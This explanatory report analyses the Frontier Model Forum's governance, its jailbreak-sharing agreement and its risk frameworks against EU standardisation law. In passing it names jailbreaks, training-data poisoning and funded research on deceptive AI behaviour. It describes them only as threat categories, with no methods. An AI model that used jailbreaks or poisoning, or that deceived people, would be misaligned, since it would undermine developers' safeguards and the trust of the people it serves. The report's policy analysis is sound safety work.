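# The Frontier Model Forum, the AI Alliance and European Standards for Frontier AI

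## What counts as a standard, and who can set one

A technical standard is a written specification that many parties apply in the same way, so that a plug fits another maker's socket or two laboratories get the same result from the same test. Few such standards exist for the most capable AI systems, the large general-purpose models that write, program and reason across many subjects. Perhaps three or four companies know the most about testing these models for dangerous abilities, because they build them. But European law gives the legal weight of a standard only to documents from a short list of recognised bodies, and no group of AI companies is on that list. The open questions are how far the companies' knowledge can become a legal standard, and how useful it is if it cannot.

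Two industry bodies publish such knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in July 2023 to work on the safety and security of the most advanced models. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched later that year with several dozen companies, universities and research institutes, promotes the open development of AI. CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation) is an official body whose members are the national standards bodies of European countries, such as Germany's DIN. CENELEC is its counterpart for electrical engineering, and the two share a committee, JTC 21, that drafts European standards for AI.

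### Four kinds of document

People who work on AI safety use the word "standard" loosely for anything from a blog post on good testing to a text that a court may have to read. The word covers four kinds of document.

An industry best practice is a method that companies describe and recommend, with no formal adoption procedure and no duty to follow it. For example, a developer might publish its way of testing whether a model helps a novice to make a pathogen, and a competitor might copy half of it and change the rest a year later, without a vote or any duty to give notice. Best practices can therefore be written quickly and stay close to the work, but whoever writes the document decides that the method is "best".

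A consortium specification is a technical document agreed by a group of organisations that sets its own membership and rules. It can be very exact, and it can bind companies in practice even if no law requires them to follow it, because a product that departs from it may not work with other companies' products.

A formal standard is a technical specification that a recognised standards organisation has adopted under published procedures. A harmonised standard is a formal European standard drafted at the Commission's request to support an EU law.

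A text can move from one kind to another. In 2008 the World Wide Web Consortium, a membership organisation that writes the specifications of the web, published version 2.0 of its Web Content Accessibility Guidelines. From the start, the guidelines set criteria that people outside the consortium could test, such as a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background. In 2012 the international bodies ISO and IEC adopted the document as a formal standard, ISO/IEC 40500. The European standards organisations then built the criteria into a European standard, EN 301 549, and in 2018 the Commission cited a version of it in support of the EU directive on accessible public-sector websites. The criteria grew somewhat along the way but remained recognisably the consortium's, while the adopting body and the legal effect changed at each step.

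### The definition in European law

Article 2 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) contains the governing definition in Europe. It defines a standard as "a technical specification, adopted by a recognised standardisation body", meant for repeated or continuous use, "with which compliance is not compulsory". A technical specification is a document that prescribes technical requirements for a product, process, service or system. A sufficiently concrete paper from an AI company could meet that part of the definition, but a recognised standardisation body would still have to adopt it.

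The regulation mostly identifies "recognised" standards bodies by name rather than by the quality of their procedures. The international bodies are ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union. The European bodies, listed in an annex, are CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. Each member state notifies the Commission of its national bodies. The Commission may update the annex only when one of the three European organisations changes its name or structure, so adding a fourth, such as an industry forum, would require new legislation, however careful its methods.

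Even harmonised standards are not compulsory. A company may ignore one and show in some other way that it obeys the law. But once the European Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. According to the Commission, public authorities then bear the burden of proving otherwise.

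National bodies also hold the decisive votes. According to a recital of the European Union regulation, CEN and CENELEC are based on national representation, while ETSI is based on direct participation, which lets companies and other organisations join directly. Companies can send engineers to help draft standards, but since a 2022 amendment, only representatives of national bodies may decide, in any of the three organisations, whether to accept a Commission request and whether to adopt the resulting standard.

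Consortium specifications can still gain limited recognition in the EU. Under Article 13 of the regulation, the Commission may identify specifications for information and communication technology that no recognised body has adopted, so that public buyers can refer to them in tenders. The specification must have market acceptance, which working implementations from different vendors can demonstrate, and it must not conflict with European standards. It must come from a non-profit membership organisation that decides in the open and by consensus, and any essential patents must be available on reasonable terms. Consensus here means that no important part of the interests concerned maintains its opposition on substantial issues; it does not require unanimity. Identification only allows public buyers to refer to the specification; it creates no presumption that the specification's users comply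 with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence.

The Commission has proposed replacing the regulation. A Dutch government note, reproduced in 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026), records the proposal as COM(2026) 780, received on 6 October 2026. Among the reasons for the change, Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards and poor adaptation to fast-moving technology, especially software. Adach wrote for OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open source and welcomes the proposal. The Commission wants to cut the average time for making a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal would also permit wider use of outside technical specifications under defined conditions and let other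 standards developers contribute, which could matter a lot to industry bodies. It is not yet law, so the closed list still applies, and interested parties are still arguing over the proposal. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published in early December, three associations of smaller firms asked for a stronger voice in the new system.

### The World Trade Organization's principles

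International trade law approaches the matter from the other end, through the process. In November 2000 the World Trade Organization's Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade, in which governments discuss product rules that hinder trade, adopted six principles for the making of international standards. The text is in the compilation of committee decisions by the WTO (2017):

- Transparency: the standards body announces early that it plans a standard, provides drafts, and leaves enough time for written comments, which it then takes into account.
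- Openness: membership is open without discrimination to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, at every stage from the first proposal to the vote.
- Impartiality and consensus: the process favours no particular supplier, country or region, and it tries to reconcile conflicting arguments.
- Effectiveness and relevance: the standard answers regulatory and market needs, keeps up with science and does not distort competition. Where possible it prescribes a performance to reach and leaves the design free.
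- Coherence: the body avoids duplicating or contradicting the work of other international bodies.
- The development dimension: developing countries get practical help to take part, so that the process does not shut them out in effect.

These principles don't name any organisation. Weiss (2016) interprets the decision to mean that a standard is truly international because of the process used to develop it, not the name of the body behind it. The argument appeared on the website of ASTM International, which had a stake in the question because it is an American standards developer missing from the European list. Still, the interpretation fits the wording of the decision. A consortium could in theory satisfy all six principles and have no standing under the European definition.

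The two approaches partly overlap. The EU regulation's founding principles draw on the WTO's work and include transparency, openness, consensus and "independence from special interests". The last is hard to meet for any body that depends on its members' fees. Under the WTO decision, when an international standards body delegates technical work to another organisation, such as an industry group, the same principles should apply to that work. A recognised body therefore does not escape them by handing the drafting to a closed organisation.

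### Frontier AI and the AI Act's category

A standard for frontier AI has to specify which models it covers, but "frontier AI" has no single definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier AI model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months", based on either ordinary performance benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities.

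The twelve-month period in this definition lets a model count as frontier without being the best available. Suppose the best model in the world came out last month and a rival releases a slightly weaker one today. The weaker model still counts, provided it beats everything that has been in wide use for a year. The Forum deliberately set a generous threshold to bring in more organisations that could contribute to its work. The threshold also rises over time, so a model stops being frontier once a better one has been in wide use for a year.

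The AI Act does not use the word "frontier". Its category is the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, which is narrower than "frontier AI" in everyday use, a phrase that often includes the products built on a model and sometimes the companies as well. Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining frontier model* that the category covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary calculations a computer performs. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold for ordinary general-purpose models at about 10^23. According to Rijo, legislators like to count computation because it is easy to measure and hard to fake.

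The Forum compares a model with its rivals, while the Act's presumption depends on a fixed amount of training computation, so a model can meet either test without meeting the other. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is the earliest model that the research group Epoch AI counts at or above 10^25 operations. Its training computation won't change, so it will stay above that threshold. But it no longer meets the Forum's definition, because much better models have been in wide use for more than a year. A developer with efficient methods might also beat every year-old model while staying under 10^25. The Forum would call the result a frontier model. The Act's presumption would not apply, although the Commission could still designate the model individually.

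By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models above the European threshold, from 12 developers, while the Forum had six members in October 2026. A testing method written by and for the Forum's members may therefore suit only some of the companies that owe duties under European law. California and New York set a different threshold of 10^26 operations and reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

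The harmonised standards that CEN and CENELEC are drafting for the AI Act concern high-risk AI systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses such as recruitment. They do not cover the most capable models as such. A voluntary Code of Practice currently serves in place of standards for those models.

### Four tests

Four questions are more useful than the label "standard" for assessing a document: who may take part, how the text is adopted, whether an outsider can check compliance, and what follows from compliance or breach. The label is of little help because a body can call its own document a standard, and a recognised body can adopt a vague one.

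According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, a firm that wants to join must provide evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. A university or a consumer group cannot meet that condition, however much it knows about testing. JTC 21 has no such requirement, since experts apply through their national standards body. But *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022) notes that national committees typically charge a fee and that CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts for their time. The right to apply is worth less to someone who cannot afford to spend several years in meetings. The WTO's wording about shutting countries out in effect covers the same problem for governments.

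A proper procedure lets someone who dislikes the text find out when it will be decided, object in writing, and see what became of the objection. CEN and CENELEC send a complete draft to the national bodies for comment and later hold a formal vote. A company paper becomes final when its authors or their managers are satisfied. Recognised bodies can also fall short on procedure. Pouget and colleagues point out that experts in the European working groups are not allowed to disclose their discussions or working drafts, and the European Ombudsman, the EU's own watchdog, calls for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

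How easily compliance can be checked depends on how the requirement is written. Pouget and colleagues give the example of lead in food. A standard can set a limit in parts per million, and any competent laboratory can then test a sample. They doubt that the experts on high-risk AI will find similar numbers, because the field is too varied and lacks decades of experience, so its standards will probably rely on expert judgement. The difficulty is at least as great for frontier models. If a document asks for "rigorous evaluation" without defining it, two honest assessors can disagree about whether the same company complies. Even a precise test is of little use to outsiders who cannot access the model or see how the developer ran the test. Conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product, system or organisation meets specified requirements, needs a clear requirement and access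 to the evidence.

Harmonised standards and industry guidance differ most in their consequences. A company that follows a cited harmonised standard gains the presumption of conformity. Pouget and colleagues write that following an industry alliance's guidance does not bring this presumption, though the guidance may arrive sooner or fit a particular case better. The contrast is less clear when a company departs from either one. Departing from a harmonised standard does not in itself break the law, but the company loses the easy way of showing that it complies. A company that departs from an industry best practice may face no penalty unless it agreed in a contract to follow the practice or belongs to a body that can discipline its members.

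## The Frontier Model Forum: members, purpose and governance

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023 and invited other developers to join. According to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023), the four companies wanted to promote safety research and standards and to work out best practices for the more capable models they were developing. In October they announced Chris Meserole as executive director. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, according to the dated list in the Forum's *Publications*.

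### Membership

Amazon and Meta were probably still members of the Frontier Model Forum in August 2026, although its homepage named only the four founders. The homepage probably just credits the founders. In *The AI Security Landscape*, written testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June, Meserole (2026) counted six member firms, including Amazon and Meta, and there were still six in October. In the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, published in November, a vice-president at Amazon Web Services welcomed the framework and said that Amazon had contributed to it. Managers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI also endorsed it. Nobody from Meta did, but that is weak evidence that Meta had left.

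An applicant to the Frontier Model Forum must be able to develop or deploy frontier models, show a record on safety, and commit to the Forum's work. The Forum spelled out the last two conditions in 2024. A company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks. It needs an internal review process that can delay or suspend a model's release. It must also support outside evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society, and take part in and help fund the Forum's activities for at least three years.

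The safety conditions would exclude a company that publicly denies the danger. The capability condition excludes far more organisations, including independent testing firms and small companies that build products on someone else's model. At least six of the 12 developers that Epoch AI had counted above the EU's computing threshold by June 2025 are also outside the Forum. Non-members include Elon Musk's xAI, France's Mistral and all the Chinese developers, though some may never have applied.

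### Legal form, board and money

The Forum is a Delaware corporation with 501(c)(6) tax status, the category in American law for trade associations and other business leagues. Unlike a charity, which has to serve the public, a business league may serve the common interests of its industry. Business leagues may also lobby, but the Forum has a policy against it. In the testimony, Meserole promised not to advocate specific policy measures, but did advise policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information "rather than creating entirely new channels". The Forum runs one of the existing channels. That may well be good advice, but there is little difference here between informing Congress and lobbying it.

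Each voting member appoints one director, according to the Forum's first tax return, which the website Siviq reproduces. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists six:

| Member | Joined | Director | Post at the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | May 2024 | Nicole Foster | Director, Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | founder | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
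| Google | founder | Owen Larter | Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind |
| Meta | May 2024 | Polina Zvyagina | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | founder | Natasha Crampton | Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| OpenAI | founder | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

At least four of the six appear from their titles to work in policy or public affairs. Working groups below them do the technical work on biology, cyberattacks, model security and frontier AI frameworks, which are developers' published policies linking dangerous capabilities to tests and safeguards.

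The founders originally planned to give outsiders a formal advisory role. Fortune (2023) reported at the launch that the Forum would establish an advisory board "over the coming months". A year later, the Forum still promised on its website that a global advisory board, with leaders from academia and civil society, would inform its work. By September 2026, the Forum had removed that sentence from the page, and its annual report lists no such board.

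Members' fees fund the Forum. In its first year, from July 2023 to June 2024, it took in $2 million in dues and spent about $1.03 million, including roughly $400,000 on pay and $200,000 on lawyers. Meserole was its only employee until March 2024. According to the Forum, revenue reached $3 million in fiscal year 2025, and the share of spending that went to programmes rose from 55% the year before to 61%, while administration fell from 42% to 35%. If members pay equal fees, $2 million from four founders and $3 million from six members both work out to $500,000 per member, which is very little for companies of this size. On this budget, the Forum can afford only a small staff and has to rely on its members for most of its expertise.

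### Three mandates

The Forum has set itself three tasks: to "identify best practices and support standards development", to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security, and to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information. It concentrates on large-scale dangers, above all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Its remit largely excludes discrimination and other harms to individual rights, which are a main concern of the AI Act.

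The Forum's first mandate commits it only to supporting the organisations that adopt standards, and so far it has mostly helped American ones. In February 2024 it became a founding member of the consortium around the US AI Safety Institute. In September 2025 it commented on an outline from NIST, the American government's standards agency, for a standard on testing and evaluating AI. The Forum lists five public comments up to July 2026, all of them to American bodies and none to the European Commission, CEN or CENELEC.

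Meserole was less careful in the testimony, which credits the Forum with having pioneered "novel risk management practices and standards". The Forum can pioneer practices, but it has no power to adopt a standard under the European definition.

### The information-sharing agreement

As part of its third mandate, the Forum announced on 28 March 2025, in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, that all its members had agreed to exchange information about dangers specific to frontier AI. The companies' experts and lawyers had spent about a year settling the scope and the legal protections. In the meantime, the Forum had tried a simpler approach. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, the Forum helped to notify researchers at the other companies.

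Under the agreement, a company that has found something first checks whether it belongs to one of three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security. Jailbreaks belong here, and so does data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the data that a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A company might share the identity of a likely attacker or the route of an attack.
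- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human direction.

If the information qualifies, the company can share it confidentially with the other members through a system the Forum built to protect trade secrets and keep the exchange within competition law. Recipients may use it only for the purposes listed in the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out nine of these purposes. For example, a company that receives a jailbreak from another member may test its own models against it, strengthen its safeguards, or generate synthetic training data to close a known safety gap. The list does not include making a model more capable or a product more attractive.

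The agreement gives members a lawful way to share what they know, but nothing in the Forum's descriptions suggests that they have to use it. It does not replace incident reporting, in which a company tells a public authority that something has gone wrong, usually because a law requires it.

Most of the shared material is technical, but the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges in its *Privacy Notice* that the material can occasionally include personal data, such as online identifiers and information about a user's prompts and the model's answers. Confidentiality duties and the same limits on use apply to these data. Still, a company that suspects a person of misuse may pass some of that person's conversation to its competitors.

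In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported the first results: members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to prepare guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts, meaning requests in biology or computer security that could come from a legitimate researcher or from an attacker. In May the Forum added that sharing had led to concrete improvements in safety and security at member firms. These results are plausible, but outsiders have to take the Forum's word for them, because it gave neither the number of items shared nor an example of a flaw that one company fixed thanks to another.

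The mandate also mentions government, academia and civil society, but none of them is part of the exchange yet. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier AI companies first. In May 2026 it was still exploring what it could appropriately share with governments.

### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum pursues its second mandate, on science, mostly through grants. In late 2023, the four founding companies and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme for research outside the companies. The donors were Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the McGovern Foundation and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. According to the Forum, a first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work on biosafety tests, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI. A second round in November 2025 gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients for work on biosecurity,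 cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The two rounds come to about $9.2 million, so the Forum's own total of more than $10 million presumably includes smaller grants outside them.

The best-known result is the Virology Capabilities Test by the non-profit SecureBio. Its 322 questions, many with original photographs and microscope images, cover practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. This knowledge is hard to get from a textbook, so a model that answers well could help someone whose experiment keeps failing, whether or not they mean well. SecureBio makes the questions available to companies' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons and planned to publish them after a review of whether publication would be dangerous.

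These tests matter for standards because a standard needs a measurement that different people can repeat, and researchers outside the companies designed these tests. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed the Fund at first, but the Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing down. The companies whose models are tested therefore now oversee the body that distributes the money, some of which came from donors that do not sell AI models.

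### Participation and procedure

The Forum is mostly closed to outside participation. Only companies can join, and only members can appoint directors. Outsiders can contribute by invitation. External biosafety experts, for example, attended meetings every two months that helped shape three of the Forum's papers. But they have no right to be invited back and no vote on what the Forum publishes.

The Forum's procedure has recently become a little more open. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on 10 November that the Forum had proposed a scale for rating how dangerous a jailbreak is, similar to the one that security teams already use for software flaws. Anyone can comment on it until 21 December 2026. But the Forum had already released the text as version 1.0, and it will review the comments "in consultation with our members" and incorporate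 what is relevant. In its announcement, it does not promise to publish the comments or explain why it rejected any. Critics of a draft European standard, by contrast, can try to persuade a national body, which has a vote.

The Forum makes a good case for a small membership, based mainly on trust. In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum argues that companies stop sharing when they fear that a disclosure will bring a penalty or a lawsuit, or help a competitor. A small group also brings together the teams building the defences, who can act on a warning the same day. Limiting membership also reduces the risk that a working jailbreak will leak to people who would misuse it.

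These reasons are weaker grounds for excluding outsiders from writing best practices, most of which the Forum publishes anyway. Meserole told Congress that AI-assisted hacking is a particular threat to small, poorly funded operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government. A rating scale for jailbreaks influences which weaknesses the companies repair first. A water utility may be harmed if they choose badly, but it has little say in the matter beyond emailing the Forum.

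The Forum could reply that the two activities are hard to separate, because some of its guidance draws on what members share in confidence. That is true, but it also makes the guidance harder for outsiders to check, since part of the evidence is secret. Their lack of a vote matters little as long as nobody has to follow the Forum's advice. It would matter more if a regulator or a standards committee adopted the advice without discussing it again. The advisory board that the founders promised in 2023 would have given some of these outsiders a regular chance to be heard without giving them access to any jailbreaks.

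## What the Frontier Model Forum has published, and whether it amounts to a standard

Between April 2025 and February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published five technical reports on how its members put their frontier AI frameworks into practice. They are its most substantial work on best practices, but the Forum does not present them as standards. The fourth, *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), describes what members do or are considering, and adds that prescribed standards for such assessments "do not exist at this time". A document can still serve much of the purpose of a standard if it is exact enough for outsiders to check whether a company follows it.

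### Choosing thresholds

*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*, which the Frontier Model Forum published in June 2025, reserves companies' frameworks for dangers that meet four conditions: the model adds to the danger beyond what existing tools such as search engines allow, the harm could be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to it, and it could come too fast to stop or reverse. Developers share no numerical threshold for "severe". The Forum mentions economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars and points to Britain's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. Each member's framework covers at least two of three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour, such as AI that carries out AI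 research by itself.

The frameworks typically use two thresholds in sequence. The first, a capability threshold, is a level of ability at which the company must assess the model further or add safeguards. One of Meta's examples is PhD-level proficiency in biology. The company can still release a model that crosses this threshold if, after adding safeguards, it decides that the remaining risk is low enough. The Forum calls this second threshold the acceptable deployment threshold. The criteria for meeting it are loose. OpenAI considers whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, so each company judges for itself whether its safeguards are adequate.

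The members also differ over what to compare a model with. One option is a fixed baseline, such as the tools anyone could use in 2023. The other is marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to whatever is available when it comes out. The Forum warns that marginal risk can lead to "risk creep". Suppose a novice has a 10% chance of completing some dangerous task with existing tools, and companies add safeguards only if a new model raises that chance by more than 5 percentage points. Four models then come out one after another, each raising the chance by 3 points. None of them triggers safeguards, yet the novice's chance is now 22%. Against a fixed baseline of 10%, the second model would have triggered them, because the total increase had reached 6 points.

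A fixed baseline can also hold back a careful company while a careless rival supplies the same ability anyway. When the Forum surveyed its members in June 2025, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment, before safeguards. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft compared a model with what was already available. OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival had released a similar system without comparable protection, provided it said so publicly and the change did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Google wrote that its own adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The Forum does not choose between these approaches, but recommends that the industry harmonise its practices.

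### Testing what a model can do

To find out whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, the company has to test it. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which the Frontier Model Forum published in April 2025 as the first in the series, describes three methods, each more costly and more realistic than the last.

A relative capability assessment compares a new model with an older one on standard benchmarks. If the new model scores consistently lower in biology than a model that the company already considers safe without safeguards, the company can stop testing. It can also stop if the scores are similar and the new model will have the same safeguards that make the older one safe. The comparison takes only days because most of it is automatic. But benchmark scores are only loosely related to real-world harm, and benchmarks become less useful as models improve. MMLU, a general knowledge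 test that the Forum lists as an early indicator, is now too easy to tell the leading models apart.

In a bottleneck assessment, specialists identify a step that stops most people from causing serious harm, such as one that requires practical laboratory skill. Testers then check whether the model can get a novice past that step. If a novice using the model still performs well below expert level, the company can conclude that the bottleneck remains. The assessment can take from a few days to a couple of weeks. Its result depends on whether the specialists chose the right bottleneck, and a model that doesn't get novices past that step may still help them cause harm in some other way.

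A threat simulation assessment runs through a large part of a dangerous scenario with harmless substitutes. For example, researchers give some novices access to the model and others only ordinary online resources, then compare how often each group succeeds. The difference is called "uplift". The Forum considers such simulations the most direct measure of risk widely available, but they are so expensive that it suggests running them periodically instead of for every model. If the sample is too small, a simulation can also miss a real effect and give a falsely reassuring result.

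In principle, a company starts with the comparison, which takes little effort, and moves on to more demanding methods only if it has to, but in practice it chooses the methods, their order, and the amount of training computation below which it uses none of them. It also decides how hard to push the model to show what it can do, which researchers call elicitation. This can change the result a lot, because a model may fail a task when asked once and succeed with better tools and several attempts. The Forum advises matching the effort that a realistic adversary would make, but two companies may imagine very different adversaries.

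The Forum acknowledges that there is no consensus on how to estimate real-world risk from a simulation. It also accepts that "any methodology that rigorously links evidence to safety conclusions may be equally valid". It gives no detailed guidance on when a model's abilities become worrying enough to require safeguards, although a standard would need this to set a pass mark.

### Safeguards and outside assessors

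In *Frontier Mitigations*, published on 30 June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum sorts safeguards into five families:

- Capability limitation keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model, for example by filtering the training data.
- Behavioural alignment trains the model to refuse harmful requests and to keep to its instructions when it works alone.
- Detection and intervention monitors how people use the model and responds to signs of misuse.
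- Access control determines who may use which abilities, and what the model itself may do on a computer.
- Ecosystem support helps others to defend themselves, for example through better monitoring of outbreaks.

Companies usually combine several of these. Each developer chooses its own combination, based partly on how it releases the model. A company that lets anyone download its model has fewer options afterwards than one that keeps the model on its own servers. The Forum describes the field as "nascent" and treats it as an open question whether training can reliably produce safe behaviour.

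Some parts of the report could support precise requirements. The Forum suggests testing safeguards both separately and together, and it names two measures for detection systems. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the system catches, and precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful, and a system catches 95 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Its recall is 95%, but it has flagged almost 10,000 harmless requests, so its precision is below 1%. If a requirement set a target only for recall, a company could meet it by blocking many legitimate users. The Forum recognises this trade-off and lets the developer decide how to balance the two measures.

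It also reports that some companies have begun to write down why they consider a release safe. For Claude 4, Anthropic published its safeguards, its reasons for considering the remaining risk low, and the conditions it had to maintain for the safeguards to keep working. This gives an assessor specific claims to check, but such documents are still far from common.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments*, from August 2025, describes three roles that outsiders can play. They can confirm a company's own work by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods, or examining its whole argument for releasing the model based on the test results. They can test the model with their own methods, which might reveal something the company's methods miss. Or they can supplement the company's staff, for example when it has no virologist.

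Only the first two roles offer any independent check, and even there the company decides whether an outside assessment is appropriate, when it happens and how deep it goes. The Forum wants assessors to have independent judgement but also to receive "only the minimum information necessary". For open-ended assessment, it also allows assessors from inside the company, provided they are sufficiently independent of the teams that ran the original tests. Such an internal review may be useful, but it is not a third-party assessment in the usual sense.

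The Forum also notes that members often have different aims for outside assessments, and that results are hard to compare because there are no technical standards for the tests. Other industries have established terms and rules for this work, including for accrediting assessors. The Forum said it would publish a guide matching its three roles to these terms, but no title on its publications list, which runs to the end of July 2026, fits that description. Without such a guide, a standards committee would have to match the roles to the terms itself.

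### Cyberattacks, the most detailed case

The fifth report applies the whole series to one danger. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, published in February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum finds an emerging consensus on two thresholds. A model crosses one of them if it significantly helps people with little expertise to conduct sophisticated attacks, and the other if it can carry out an entire attack without human help. The report also makes it possible to compare the members' thresholds, shortened here, with the public benchmarks they cite:

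| Member | Cyber threshold | Benchmarks cited |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Enables a moderately skilled person to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their use | CTIBench, Cybench, CyberMetric, SECURE |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks | Cybench, CyberGym, SWE-bench Verified |
| Google | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | SWE-bench Verified |
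| Meta | Leads to one of three outcomes, such as the automated compromise of a well-protected company network | CyberSecEval 4, Cybench |
| Microsoft | Four levels; "high" means meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks for people of low to medium skill | SecBench |
| OpenAI | Two levels; "high" includes automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | CVE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified |

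The companies agree only in broad terms. Amazon has in mind someone with an undergraduate's understanding of the subject, Microsoft has in mind someone who may know less, and Anthropic specifies no level of skill. The Forum acknowledges that nobody has defined "significant" help and that this makes it harder to compare companies. There is also little agreement on what counts as a well-protected target.

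The members have even less in common on measurement. Of the nine benchmarks, only Cybench and SWE-bench Verified appear in more than one row, and none appears in all six. SWE-bench Verified mainly tests whether a model can fix ordinary software bugs, and it is the only benchmark that Google or OpenAI shares with any other member. Members also use other tests, such as simulated break-ins on isolated computers, but they give their models different tools for them, which the Forum says makes the results hard to compare.

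The Forum advises companies to combine several tests when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, because a single test is unlikely to be enough. It lists tasks that may indicate a crossed threshold, including finding previously unknown vulnerabilities and attacking a hardened target without help, but acknowledges that it remains unclear which combination of evidence is needed. Two members could therefore follow the report, test the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

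### The shorter briefs of 2026

The Forum also publishes issue briefs, which are shorter and usually more tentative. Of the 18 on its list at the end of July 2026, eight have "early", "emerging" or "preliminary" in the title.

A 3 June brief from the Frontier Model Forum covers the security of AI agents, systems that act on their own using tools such as a web browser. The Forum sorts emerging practices by the layer they protect: the model, the guardrails and architecture around it, the software that runs it as an agent, and the tools it can use. The Forum calls the overview preliminary and ends it with a list of unsolved technical problems.

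The Frontier Model Forum's May brief on incidents separately defines information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, which people often confuse. The Forum argues that a system that mixes them up could be too broad to act on or too narrow for meaningful oversight. These definitions are probably easier to include in a formal standard than most of the Forum's work, because a committee can agree on terms without first solving a measurement problem.

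Two briefs followed in July. One covers evaluations in several languages for weapons and cyber risks. Testing a model's safety only in English provides little evidence about its safety when people use it in dozens of languages. The other discusses what may happen when AI agents operate specialised biological software. Their titles describe the contents as "emerging practices" and "preliminary risks and considerations" respectively.

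### Turning a threshold into a requirement

In the drafting rules of ISO and IEC, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. The Forum relies heavily on "may". To see what a standards committee would have to add, take the threshold for helping non-experts with cyberattacks, which most members share in some form. A first attempt at a requirement could be:

> The developer shall apply additional safeguards before release if the model significantly enables people with limited cybersecurity expertise to conduct sophisticated cyberattacks.

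This is worded as a requirement, but an assessor couldn't apply it without a metric, a test procedure, a pass mark and evidence.

The Forum's reports do suggest a metric. In a controlled trial, uplift is the success rate of the people who have the model minus the success rate of those who don't. If 10% of the control group and 20% of the group with the model complete a simulated attack, the uplift is 10 percentage points. But the model also doubles the success rate, which sounds much worse. A company could report whichever figure looks better, so the standard has to prescribe one. Suppose the committee chooses the difference in percentage points.

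Writing the test procedure takes more work. The committee has to decide whether "limited expertise" means that of a computer science student or of someone who has never written a program. It has to specify the simulated network, the time allowed and the version of the model. Testing a version that refuses most requests would show the effect of the safeguards, but the threshold is meant to cover what the model could do without them. The committee also has to decide what the control group may use. If its members can use last year's best AI model, the uplift will be smaller than if they have only a search engine. The committee therefore cannot write the procedure without settling the dispute over baselines.

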